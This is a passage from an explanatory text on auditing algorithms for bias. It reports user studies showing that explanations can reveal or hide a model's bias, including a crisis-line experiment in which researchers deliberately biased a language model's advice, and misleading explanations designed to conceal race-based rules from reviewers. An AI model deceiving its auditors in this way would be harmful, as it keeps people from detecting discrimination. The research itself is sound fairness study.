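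An auditor who can run the model can test the effect of race directly, without waiting for a counterfactual explanation to mention it. Wachter and colleagues describe an approach by Matt Kusner and others that changes a person's race or sex and requires the decision to stay the same. A simpler test, switching only the recorded race, would reveal that the invented law school's decisions depend on race. But this test, like any counterfactual about race, needs race to be an input, so it would have found nothing in the health-care model, which didn't include it. Wachter and colleagues also point out that dependence on a protected characteristic doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, since the law sometimes accepts a justification.

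This is why they prefer large-scale statistical analysis for finding systematic bias. Large samples also help show whether a gap is due to chance, which a refused applicant cannot judge from one case. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The standard error of that 10-point gap is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. With 2,000 of each and the same approval rates, the standard error is 1.6 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

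### Do people notice bias when they see an explanation?

People can notice bias when an explanation shows it directly. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 818 people, mostly with little knowledge of machine learning, each judged a loan model from seven applications. One of the seven showed an otherwise identical man and woman, only one of whom got the loan. Sex was an input to the model, so the displays could show its effect.

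Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of the link between understanding the model and trusting it less. Each point on the comprehension scale was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. When the analysis controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no clear effect on trust.

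Three further experiments tested whether these links were causal. The table gives the effect of each change in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the size and direction of each input's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the biased model but change the display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

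The first two rows are encouraging for explanation, because people's trust moved in the direction the model's behavior justified. The third row is worrying because a busier display, with extra charts that appeared when people hovered over an input, made the same biased model look fairer and more trustworthy.

Self-interest had a much larger effect than any of these designs. People's trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they thought it would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one. They were also much less likely to see it as biased.

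It is also unclear how much participants were detecting bias and how much they were reacting to the word "sex" in a list of inputs. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex and age. Gender bias in AI is also a familiar topic, and the displays had only a few inputs. It would be much harder to spot bias that came from a postcode in a list of forty inputs.

The kind of explanation affects what people notice. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed more than 160 crowd workers four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts reoffending. The workers judged some kinds less fair than others, whatever the model did. Some kinds were better at exposing a problem throughout the model, while others were better at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. People's existing opinions about algorithms also influenced their judgments, so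 two reviewers given the same explanation may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

Noticing bias is useful only if people then make fairer decisions. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested whether explanations lead to such decisions in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), in which people used a model's advice to guess someone's occupation from a short biography. When the explanation highlighted words that plainly signalled gender, people overruled more of the advice that followed gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted more of the stereotyped mistakes. The explanations did not help them tell right advice from wrong in either case. The highlighted words changed people's sense of fairness, which in turn changed how often they followed the model.

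### Biased advice in an emergency

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, found that the wording of advice can matter more than the user's expertise. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The experimenters randomly varied the man's race and religion.

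Without AI, neither group showed a detectable bias. Some participants then received recommendations from a language model that Adam and colleagues had deliberately biased using only 2,000 short example sentences. With its advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim as for a man whose religion the summary didn't mention. If clinicians would call the police for 30 percent of white men, the first ratio would mean 40 percent for Black men. The advice affected the other participants about as much, so clinical experience offered little protection.

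The bias disappeared from people's decisions when the same model only flagged a risk of violence and did not recommend an action. This changed the wording without adding an explanation, and people had to judge the case themselves. But clinicians also followed the unbiased model less closely when it gave flags. Its advice to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.74 as a recommendation but by only 1.57 as a flag. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have put people on their guard. A name or an accent might have drawn out prejudices that this experiment missed.

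No participant could have discovered the model's bias from the eight calls, because each person saw only one version of each call, with one race and one religion, and never learned what the model would have advised for the same man with a different background. Explanations might not have helped, since heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the deliberately biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

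### Explanations that conceal bias

The experiments so far used explanations that were meant to inform, but a company could choose explanations that hide a model's bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the effect of such explanations on 41 law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The model used race and gender to judge whether a defendant was safe to release. About one in ten of the students who saw its actual rules would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with a large majority of those who saw explanations that left out race and gender.

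The misleading explanations reproduced nearly all of the model's outputs, so checking how well they matched the model would not have revealed a problem. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The students' comments confirm that they mostly looked for race and gender and were reassured when they found neither. The same habit led people to condemn a fairer loan model because it listed sex.

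Letting people ask their own questions seems to help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more students a tool for exploring the model from several angles, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the idea fits the other evidence, because asking how a model treats different races is a small audit in itself.

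### What explanation adds to an audit

Explanation is most useful after a comparison of groups has found a gap, when someone has to work out where it comes from. Suppose a bank uses the two-weight loan formula, twice income minus three times debt, and an audit finds that men average 65 points and women 53. For a formula of this kind, the gap between two groups' average scores splits exactly into one part for each input:

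$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_k w_k\,\bigl(\bar{x}_{A,k} - \bar{x}_{B,k}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is a group's average score, $w_k$ is the weight on input $k$, and $\bar{x}_k$ is the group's average for that input. If men earn 40 on average and women 34, and both owe 5, the whole gap of $2 \times 6 = 12$ points comes from income. With a neural network, the bank could average feature attributions in the same way, but the result would be only as reliable as the attributions.

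The bank still has to decide whether the weight given to income is justified. If income predicts repayment equally well for men and women, the bank may have a defence. If women repay more reliably than men with the same income, the formula underestimates how likely women are to repay, which the bank can discover only from repayment records.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later health, so they could both find a bias and reduce it. ProPublica had only the scores and the arrest records, which were enough to find a disparity but not to trace its cause. Neither needed explanations of individual scores. For auditors, access to the data and a plain statement of the target are therefore more useful than the explanations a company prepares for its customers.

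Individual explanations can still provide evidence that statistics can't. A comparison of thousands of loans may prove that a bank treats Black applicants worse without showing that it wronged a particular applicant. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the model's output in that case depended on race, which is evidence the applicant can take to a regulator or a court. But applicants can count on getting such a counterfactual only if race is an input to the model, the search for counterfactuals happens to change it, and the bank is willing to include the result in its letter.
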